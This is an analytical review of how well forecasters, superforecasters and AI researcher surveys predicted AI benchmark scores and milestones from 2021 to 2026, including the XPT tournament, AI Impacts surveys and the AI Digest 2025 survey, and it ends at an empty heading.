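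Hypermind's limit on spread may have made a difference to Lifland's result on MMLU. He later guessed that if he had been free to choose the spread, there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the result. On MATH he hadn't used all the spread that Hypermind allowed. He thought he might have put more weight on high scores if the site had let him combine several curves, but that the actual result of 50.3% would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. He missed badly on two questions but still finished 70th of the 146 forecasters, slightly above average, which was possible only because most of the others had missed badly too.

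A separate forecast gives better evidence, because it was made in a tool that accepted any distribution. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, and Samotsvety had given only about a one in four chance that the score would be higher than that even in 2026. Its forecast for 2022 would presumably have put 50.3% much further into the tail.

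Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. He had no recorded forecasts from them, so he relied on indirect evidence. He considered himself more optimistic about progress than the typical researcher, yet he had called the Hypermind forecasts for MATH aggressive. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

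### The 2023 round

Steinhardt then entered the competition himself. On 17 July 2022 he published his reasoning and his distributions for the June 2023 MATH and MMLU scores. The Metaculus crowd's distributions on that date were very similar but leaned slightly more towards fast progress. Hypermind's forecasters could revise until 14 August, so they had four more weeks of information and could read his post.

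The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. They fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions, so he had slightly overestimated the MATH score and slightly underestimated the MMLU score. Both results were also well inside the Metaculus distributions.

Hypermind's crowd missed MMLU badly for a second time. In July, Steinhardt had publicly called its median of 72.5% too low. He calculated that someone could reach 74.2% just by combining the methods of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla. On MATH, he judged that the crowd had beaten him, because its distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result. But he ranked the crowd below both himself and Metaculus overall, because the MMLU result fell far outside its distribution.

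This round is a useful contrast with 2022, but it has only two questions, with a lead time of less than a year, and Steinhardt graded his own work. He and Metaculus also made their forecasts just after Minerva had shown how fast scores could move.

Even the outcome depended on details of the rules. The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. A stronger version scored about ten points higher, but its training data broke the contest's rules. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, but that wouldn't have counted either because the question assumed that models had no calculator. A narrow interval around 80% would have been wrong under the official rules but about right under slightly looser ones.

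Steinhardt had published his reasons, so he could check them as well as his numbers. On MMLU he had correctly expected general improvements in language models to matter more than methods tailored to the exam. GPT-4 set the record without special training for it. On MATH he named most of the sources of progress but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. He also forgot that a new record holder could do less of something than the old one. OpenAI's system trained on 1.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of mathematical material, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. These two oversights pushed his forecast in opposite directions, so the 41st percentile makes his model of progress look somewhat better than it was.

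Later summaries blur the difference between the two rounds. Sarma and colleagues write that across the whole experiment, from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress and results fell in the far right tail. That was true in 2022, but in 2023 only of the Hypermind crowd on MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* pairs the 2023 results with the view that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters. Steinhardt had held that view a year earlier, based on informal conversations, but reversed it after seeing experts' written forecasts. He attributed the change partly to effort, since the written forecasts were precise and carried a small reward for accuracy, and partly to the kind of expert who volunteers to make such forecasts.

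### The targets for 2024 and 2025

The longest forecasts in the contest matter most for comparing formats over several years, but they have the poorest record of resolution. Steinhardt's detailed gradings cover 2022 and 2023. A parallel Metaculus question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed on 29 June 2025 and was due to resolve two months later, but was still unresolved in October 2025.

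Even so, the approximate answer for MATH is clear. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, reported in May 2025 that recent language models had largely saturated MATH, scoring close to the maximum. The 2021 forecast of just over 50% for June 2025 was therefore roughly 40 points too low, an error about as large as the one for 2022.

However, this error is harder to interpret than the one for 2022 because scores on MATH had reached their ceiling. A forecast of 95% for 2025 would look almost perfect whether models had reached that level one month or two years earlier.

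### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT was a much larger exercise, and AI benchmarks were only a small part of it. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers wrote 59 questions, many covering several dates, and the Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 in all.

Participants worked through four stages. They first forecast alone, then discussed and revised their answers in online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Finally, the teams read summaries that other teams had written and could revise once more.

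The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Later dates were too far off to wait for the outcome, so the organisers compared each forecast with the median forecast of participants whom the forecaster hadn't met in the tournament. That method could reward people for guessing the popular answer, but it didn't apply to the benchmark questions discussed here.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about existential risks, especially long-run risks from AI. The two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views.

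### What XPT participants expected of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published an accuracy report that year and summarised it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the resolved questions concerned AI capability: the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test with long passages), and the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

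The first two columns of figures show the probability each group assigned to what happened. For a benchmark, this is most naturally read as the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, so a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given 50%. The last two columns convert these probabilities into the narrowest centred prediction interval that would have contained the outcome.

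| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Interval needed, superforecasters | Interval needed, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 81% | 57% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 86% | 50% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 60% | 13% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 95% | 83% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | | |

If the superforecasters had published 80% intervals based on these figures, only the QuALITY interval would have contained the outcome. The MATH interval would have missed by a little and the Olympiad interval by a lot. The experts' intervals would have contained three of the four outcomes, about the share expected of 80% intervals.

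All eight probabilities are below 50%, so both groups expected slower progress in every case. Well-calibrated forecasters should be too high about as often as too low. But the four outcomes had a common cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, so they are much weaker evidence of poor calibration than four unrelated outcomes would be. A well-calibrated group that happened to underestimate this one trend would also have missed in the same direction four times.

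The Olympiad result looks like the worst failure, but part of it was chance. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five happened to be no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. If the set had included one more very hard problem, neither model would have reached gold. The accuracy of a threshold forecast like this depends on luck in a single exam, but a probability of 2.3% left very little room for good luck.

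Some of the superforecasters' early ranges were narrow. In the opening stage, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%. Minerva scored 50.3% at about the time they were answering, so they had given a 5% chance to a score more than about five points above Minerva's. Many of them evidently hadn't heard of Minerva, and later in the tournament they raised their forecasts considerably. The AI experts' forecasts were higher from the beginning, perhaps only because they had already heard about Minerva's result.

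Steinhardt made an interim check in August 2023, before the 2024 outcomes were known. He used Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the outcomes, since its crowd had a year of extra information. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' revised 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The corresponding figures for the AI experts were 15% and 30%. If the groups' ranges had been right, all four numbers would have been near 5%. The probabilities in the final report reflect less badly on the superforecasters, since both of their figures are above 5%. However, a group's average probability can differ from what its median 95th percentile implies.

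### Accuracy across all 38 questions

The experts' advantage disappears across all resolved questions. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate, and the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and using it puts questions about percentages, dollars and tonnes on a common scale. On a bell curve, a gain of 0.18 standard deviations moves a forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

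Climate technology helps to explain why the experts did no better overall. Forecasters were too optimistic about it, and the experts were the more optimistic group:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

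The experts' median forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the actual amount. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Their better results on AI could therefore reflect special insight or a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own field. Four AI outcomes are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

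A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th.

When some forecasters guess too high and others too low, their errors offset each other in the median, which is then closer to the truth than most of the individual forecasts. The median can't correct an error that nearly everybody makes. On the AI questions, most participants guessed too low, so the group's median was too low as well.

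Individual forecasters also beat neither the "no change" nor the trend baseline. The combined forecasts showed weak signs of beating "no change" but didn't beat trend continuation. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. "No change" is an excellent forecast of whether a country will use a nuclear weapon in the next two years, but it would have been a poor one for MATH, where scores kept rising towards the maximum.

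Trend continuation would have been hard to define for MATH. A line fitted on 29 June 2022 would have been nearly flat, with the record stuck at about 7%, while one fitted two days later would have reflected a gain of more than 40 points in a year and soon passed 100%. The baselines' success over all 38 questions is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on AI questions alone.

The organisers also tested whether accurate short-run forecasters held particular views about long-run risk. They sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A person's score on these questions therefore gives no reason to trust their view of long-run AI risk more or less than anyone else's. However, the test could have missed a weak relationship, because the number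 of questions was modest and participants differed little in accuracy.

### Did the participants know or care enough about AI?

Critics can reasonably say that the forecasters were the wrong people, or that they weren't trying very hard. The composition of the XPT gives some support to the first criticism. Its estimates of extinction risk from AI came from 88 superforecasters, 44 experts in other fields and only 27 AI experts. The organisers had apparently chosen experts for their publications on extinction risks, and one participant recalled meeting nobody with substantial experience of machine learning.

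The format also left participants little attention for each question. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. Participants had to search many web pages for new discussion. On Hypermind, forecasters had little reason to share useful reasoning because they were competing for a fixed prize pool.

Two of the errors look like gaps in knowledge. Superforecasters in the XPT's opening stage were unaware of Minerva, and Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was lower than a combination of published methods would have scored. The XPT's AI experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on the AI questions. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the experts also predicted earlier dates for several capability milestones.

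But a lack of knowledge or effort explains only part of the error. Samotsvety had a good record and an interest in AI, and Steinhardt paid its members well, but the group still expected much slower progress on MATH than occurred. Steinhardt knew the dataset better than almost anyone and had thought the Hypermind crowd too optimistic. The XPT's experts gave the Olympiad result an 8.6% chance. The most relevant information was also confidential. At least one participant in both tournaments had known GPT-4's MMLU score for months before OpenAI announced it, and stayed out of the MMLU question for that reason.

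Discussion with other participants didn't always make forecasts better either. One XPT question was about the cost of the largest AI training run in 2030. By one participant's account, the AI experts lowered their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million during the tournament. The arguments for low figures included claims that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that companies were cutting spending. By 2023, press estimates for a single planned model had already reached $150 million. Very few experts answered some of the questions on computing, so one or two people may have caused much of the shift.

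Many superforecasters doubted that recent progress differed from earlier waves of AI hype, a defensible view in 2022. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased towards faster progress. The record up to then gave no clear reason to raise every forecast.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same order among the groups when comparing newer forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. These forecasters could have read about the mistakes of 2022, so unfamiliarity with the subject is a weaker explanation for their errors than for the earlier ones.

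### How much the distributions helped

Neither tournament had one group for point estimates and another for ranges or scenarios, so the only comparison available is between a forecast distribution and its own median.

The distributions let readers tell an ordinary miss from a serious one. The superforecasters forecast too low on both QuALITY and the Olympiad, but they had given the QuALITY outcome a one in five chance and the Olympiad outcome about one in forty. Medians alone would not show that difference, or that Hypermind's forecasters had considered the actual 2022 MATH score almost impossible.

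A forecast can show how surprising a result was without reducing the scoring penalty for it. Consider three invented forecasts for MATH in June 2022, all with a median of 12.7%. The first is a point estimate. The second spreads its probability evenly from 7% to 18.4%, roughly in line with forecasters who thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The third spreads half of its probability evenly from 7% to the median and the other half from the median to 60%. The table gives each forecast's CRPS for the actual result and for 7%, which would have been the result if Google had announced Minerva a day later.

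| Forecast | CRPS if the result is 7% | CRPS if the result is 50.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, 12.7% | 5.7 | 37.6 |
| Narrow range, 7% to 18.4% | 3.8 | 35.7 |
| Long upper tail, 7% to 60% | 7.3 | 19.4 |

After Minerva, the narrow range reduces the penalty by only 5%, while the long upper tail cuts it almost in half without changing the median. If the announcement had come a day later, the long-tailed forecast would have scored less than two points worse than the point estimate. A forecaster who believed a jump was even modestly likely would have done well to include the long tail.

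Small differences at the edge of a distribution can also matter. In 2022 Steinhardt and the XPT's AI experts had almost the same median for the 2024 MATH score, 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed 95% and a 7% chance that it would exceed 97.5%. Steinhardt attributed his higher 95th percentile mainly to practice at calibration, since most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval needs to be.

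## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The Hypermind contest and the XPT each drew on fewer than 200 people, many of them generalists. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has instead asked thousands of AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, each time inviting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The table covers the first three rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describe these rounds.

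| Round | People invited | Replies | Median year, all tasks | Median year, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors from the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | All authors from five conferences and a journal whose addresses the team could find, about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

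The fourth round, from December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. The results came out in 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

"All tasks" refers to the year in which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "all occupations" refers to the year in which machines could do the same for every job. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

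The surveys also ask about narrower milestones, 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. These include winning at poker, folding laundry, writing a school essay, finding and patching a security flaw, and proving publishable theorems. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2023 each respondent saw only four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

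### From three answers to a median year

For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Among people who named the years themselves in 2023, the median answers for "all tasks" were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers turn such answers into a group forecast in three steps:

1. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a curve over future dates with a long right tail, and two numbers determine its shape and scale. The best fit is the one with the smallest squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities.
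2. For each future year, they average the fitted probabilities of all respondents.
3. They report the year in which this average reaches 50%.

A gamma curve can match the answers above well. If it reaches 50% at 20 years, it can also reach 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at 53. But a gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can't match every set of three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98% for the same period. When he refitted the data with curves that pass through all three points, the group forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

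The averaging method matters more. The survey team averages probabilities rather than years, because it codes an answer of "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 90% chance of "all tasks" was about 457,000 years. But averaging probabilities lets a minority move the curve. If five people give 0%, 0%, 5%, 45% and 100% for some year, the mean is 30% and the median is 5%. Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very little confidence that it is better. The median always produced a more concentrated forecast than the mean, so the width of the group's prediction interval depends partly on which of the two is used.

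### What the median year hides

The average probability for "all tasks" reaches 50% in 2047. This would happen if every respondent gave a 50% chance by 2047, or if half were certain that machines would be able to do all tasks by then and the other half were certain that they wouldn't.

Respondents' answers vary widely. Among those who named the year with a 50% chance, the 15th percentile was 7 years away and the 85th percentile was 50 years away. Among those who gave a probability for 40 years ahead, the same percentiles were 10% and 95%. Adamczewski found that answers on "all occupations" for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so an average of about 50% would describe a view that few of these respondents held.

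The published charts can make respondents seem to agree more than they do, because they show a narrow 95% band around the average curve. This band shows how precisely the survey measured the average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. The published band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people replied, not because they agreed more.

Adamczewski recommends never summarizing the survey by its median year alone. He combines the questions on tasks and occupations and reports two points: the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also reports the spread of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of experts give chances from 1% to 60%. He found seven papers that quoted a date from the 2023 survey, and six of them gave only the result for tasks, which is 69 years earlier than the result for occupations.

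### "What year?" or "what probability?"

To test whether the form of the question affects the answers, the researchers randomly assign half of the respondents to give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For "all tasks" the last period is 40 years, a mistake from the first survey that the team kept for consistency.) A forecaster with a settled view would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either form.

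| 2023 question | Median answers when asked for years | Median answers when asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| All occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

After curve fitting and averaging, the forecast for "all tasks" reached 50% in 17 years (2040) among people who named years, and in 34 years (2057) among those who gave probabilities. If AI Impacts had used only one version of the question, its headline forecast would have been one of these dates. Asking for probabilities also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

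The effect also appears in the narrower questions. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. Among respondents asked instead for the year by which the chance would reach 90%, at least 85% named a year before 2073.

Respondents were randomly assigned a form, so the difference didn't arise because different kinds of people chose each one. Respondents may have taken the list of 10, 20 and 50 years as a sign that these were sensible periods to consider, but the surveys didn't test whether this caused the difference.

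The gap between forecasts for "all tasks" and "all occupations" may be another effect of wording. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is made of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet the median forecasts have been more than sixty years apart in all three rounds. The questions also differ in other ways, since only the one on tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the one on occupations comes after questions about four particular jobs.

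This is direct evidence that the form of a question changes the forecast, but it doesn't show which form is more accurate. Asking respondents to name years produces earlier dates, so those forecasts will look more accurate for milestones that arrive early and less accurate for those that arrive late. Both groups also gave three points on a distribution, so the experiment doesn't compare ranges with single numbers.

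### How the medians moved

Between 2016 and 2022, the median for "all tasks" moved by one year. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years closer, and the median for "all occupations" moved 48 years closer. Question form doesn't explain the shift, because even the form that produced later forecasts in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. The wider pool of respondents doesn't explain it either, since researchers who had published at the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

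Forecast dates for the narrower milestones moved less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and found that 3 had moved earlier and 15 later. As a group, researchers had come to expect machines to master all tasks sooner, but many of the individual tasks later.

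The method may explain part of this odd result. The researchers kept every task from 2016 on the list, even those they might have considered already achieved. A gamma curve covers only future dates, so its median always falls after the survey. When a system can already do a task, the forecast date therefore moves later with each new round.

These comparisons are also between different groups of people. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in late 2019. Those respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant. New respondents in 2019 gave 2060.

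### Milestones since reached

The next table compares some milestones with the survey forecasts. All the achievement dates except the last are approximate, because nobody set a test for the other milestones in advance.

| Milestone | Survey | Median year | Reached | Rough probability given by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | About 2023 | 45% |
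| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 | 40% |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | By 2026 | A third or more |
| Fine-tune an open language model | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | By 2026 | A third or more |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | 4% |

The last column is an estimate, because a median year alone doesn't give the probability for any other year. It assumes that the milestone has the same chance of arriving in each year until it does. This assumption fits the two main curves from 2023 well. For "all tasks", Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and the assumption gives 11% by 2027. For "all occupations", the reported and estimated chances by 2037 are both 10%.

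On this estimate, the first four milestones arrived somewhat early, but not surprisingly so. The forecast for the mathematical problem was badly wrong. Todd reports a median forecast of about 2054 from a December 2024 survey. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. The median was 28 years too late, and the expected wait was about 17 times too long. An 80% prediction interval from the estimated curve would have begun in 2029, also too late.

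Respondents also misjudged which tasks were hard. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem or produce publishable theorems.

Counting only the milestones AI has reached overstates how often researchers were too cautious, because it leaves out the ones they expected too soon. It would be fairer to grade every milestone. In the 2016 survey, respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2026. Well-calibrated forecasts would not imply that all 20 had been reached by then. If each had exactly a 50% chance, the expected number would be ten, though the actual number could be far higher or lower because the milestones depend on the same advances in AI.

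### Deciding when a milestone was reached

Grading all 32 would be hard because many of the descriptions are loose. The banking milestone requires a telephone service that doesn't annoy customers more than human operators do. Another requires "good answers" to questions that have no definite correct answer. The school essay has to "pass plagiarism detectors", but these looked for copied text in 2016 and some now also look for machine-written text, so the same essay could pass a 2016 detector and fail a current one.

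The definition of "feasible" is another problem, because a task can be feasible even if no one has done it. One milestone is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. According to the survey's notes, the champion Lee Sedol has played about 50,000 games, while the program AlphaGo trained on perhaps a hundred million. If no laboratory has a reason to try, no public result will settle the question. Another milestone is to write a novel "good enough" for the bestseller list, but whether a novel makes the list also depends on publicity.

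Even the mathematical milestone has no clear date. The 2023 version requires a system to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems "without more input from humans", but doesn't specify whether a hint about the method counts as input. If a laboratory could have found the Navier–Stokes proof within a year of starting, the task was already feasible in late 2025, when the estimated curve put its probability at only about 2%. Any other problem on the list would also have counted, which makes the task easier than solving a particular one. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026.

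Stricter rules avoid some of these arguments but create a different delay. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently, and it doesn't resolve until a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. At one point, the median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035, with about a one in four chance before 2030. That median is almost twenty years earlier than the survey's, despite the stricter conditions. The two groups differed in size, expertise and forecasting experience, so the wording can't be the only reason for the gap.

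### How much quick answers can show

In 2023 AI Impacts paid each respondent $50, or gave the same amount to charity, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The payment did not depend on accuracy, and respondents could not discuss their answers or revise them later. The researchers discarded some answers from 206 people who gave an event a lower chance of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

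Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias by comparing 369 people who replied in 2023 with 589 who didn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. Researchers from Asia were also less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied there expected machines to master all tasks 11 years sooner than other respondents did. Their underrepresentation would have made the group's forecast slightly too late. Enthusiasts for the subject were a small minority, since only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive.

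This low figure also means that most respondents were giving quick opinions on a question they had seldom studied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and sees little reason to consider them highly reliable. She argues that they are still worth collecting because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of the official making the decision.

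The surveys are better evidence of what the field believes than of what will happen. They are large enough to estimate average opinion fairly precisely, and their nearly identical questions let readers track it over time. But respondents are anonymous and mostly answer once, so the published results can't be used to tell whether a particular researcher is well calibrated or learns from mistakes. That requires surveying the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does.

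## The 2025 AI forecasting survey and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts asks about milestones that may be decades away and describes many of them loosely. Two newer projects mainly collect forecasts of numbers on a set date, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, ran one of them with the AI Futures Project at the end of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the other, a repeated panel called LEAP. Both let people give a range as well as a median, and some of the forecast dates have now passed.

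### The survey's forecasts for the end of 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the AI Digest survey, which was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents could forecast five benchmark scores, the combined revenue of three AI companies and public concern about technology, and answer four yes-or-no questions about risk. About 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less.

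The table shows the results Epoch AI published. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and the last column gives the share of these intervals that contained the result.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
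| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the median for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. But the median for Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity competition tasks, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. It later raised that figure to 72.6%, which doubled the error to almost 13 points.

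The median forecast was still closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change on six of the seven measures. The exception was public concern, which hardly moved, although the median respondent expected it to more than quadruple.

Respondents' written reasons help explain the misses. On Cybench, many didn't extend the existing trend, and some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to train their models hard for a benchmark that featured in many product announcements. Epoch AI considers this argument sound and suspects the overestimate may just be chance.

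Some of the apparent accuracy also depends on how the organisers resolved the questions. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks two other leading models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents had forecast scores on a partly different test.

### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecast

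About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3 and said the model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath. The previous record was 2%. According to Binksmith and colleagues, o3's score already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result of 40.7%, and the median afterwards was about 10 points above it. The early median was therefore roughly 10%, and the later one roughly 50%. The combined median of 40% was almost exact because about a third of respondents answered before the announcement and two-thirds after it. A different closing date would have changed this mix and made the survey look less accurate.

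The late respondents also started from a slightly misleading figure. The 24% was OpenAI's own result, but Epoch AI's tests would determine the answer, and o3's highest score on those was 18.7%. Others overreacted too. Epoch AI's reviewer wrote in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and the 65.7% forecast on Metaculus was 25 points too high.

### Why the revenue forecast was too low

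The median forecast for revenue was about half the actual figure. Epoch AI doubts that respondents confusing annualised revenue with the total for the year explains much of the gap. Of the 33 respondents who gave reasons, nine clearly used annualised revenue and only two clearly used the yearly total.

An out-of-date starting figure explains more. The organisers told respondents that the three companies had combined annualised revenue of about $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure was from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024.

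The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the stated starting figure. The same growth from the actual starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion. The stated starting figure and the expected growth were each too low by a factor of about 1.4, so each accounts for about half of the error on a logarithmic scale.

Ajeya Cotra's account in Planned Obsolescence fits this explanation. She had misread the question as asking about total revenue, and her forecast of $17 billion happened to match that total. But she then realised she had multiplied the organisers' starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading hadn't affected her answer. Eight forecasters on Metaculus arrived at nearly the same number, $16.3 billion.

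The organisers also gave respondents an outdated starting figure for Cybench. They listed the best score as 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Forecasters who add expected growth to a starting figure will carry over its error, and a wider range helps only if they doubt the figure.

### What the survey's intervals show

Across all seven measures, 702 of the 906 intervals (77%) contained the result. For the five benchmarks alone, the share was 81%. Both figures are close to the intended 80% and much better than the XPT superforecasters' record on AI benchmarks over about two years.

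Even on revenue, where the result was almost twice the median forecast, 64 of 111 intervals contained it. A reader who saw only the $16 billion median would not have known that many respondents considered $30 billion plausible.

The 906 intervals cover only seven outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence than 906 intervals on separate outcomes would be. If everyone had given the same interval for revenue, coverage on that question would have been either 0% or 100%. Only 35% to 40% of those who answered a question added a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. Epoch AI also reports coverage but not interval widths, so an interval score can't be calculated.

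The results were less favourable on the yes-or-no questions. Respondents gave median probabilities of 60% that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. In May 2025 the organisers had expected to leave the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats unresolved, because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Without that question, the average would have been 0.14.

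### Individual scores

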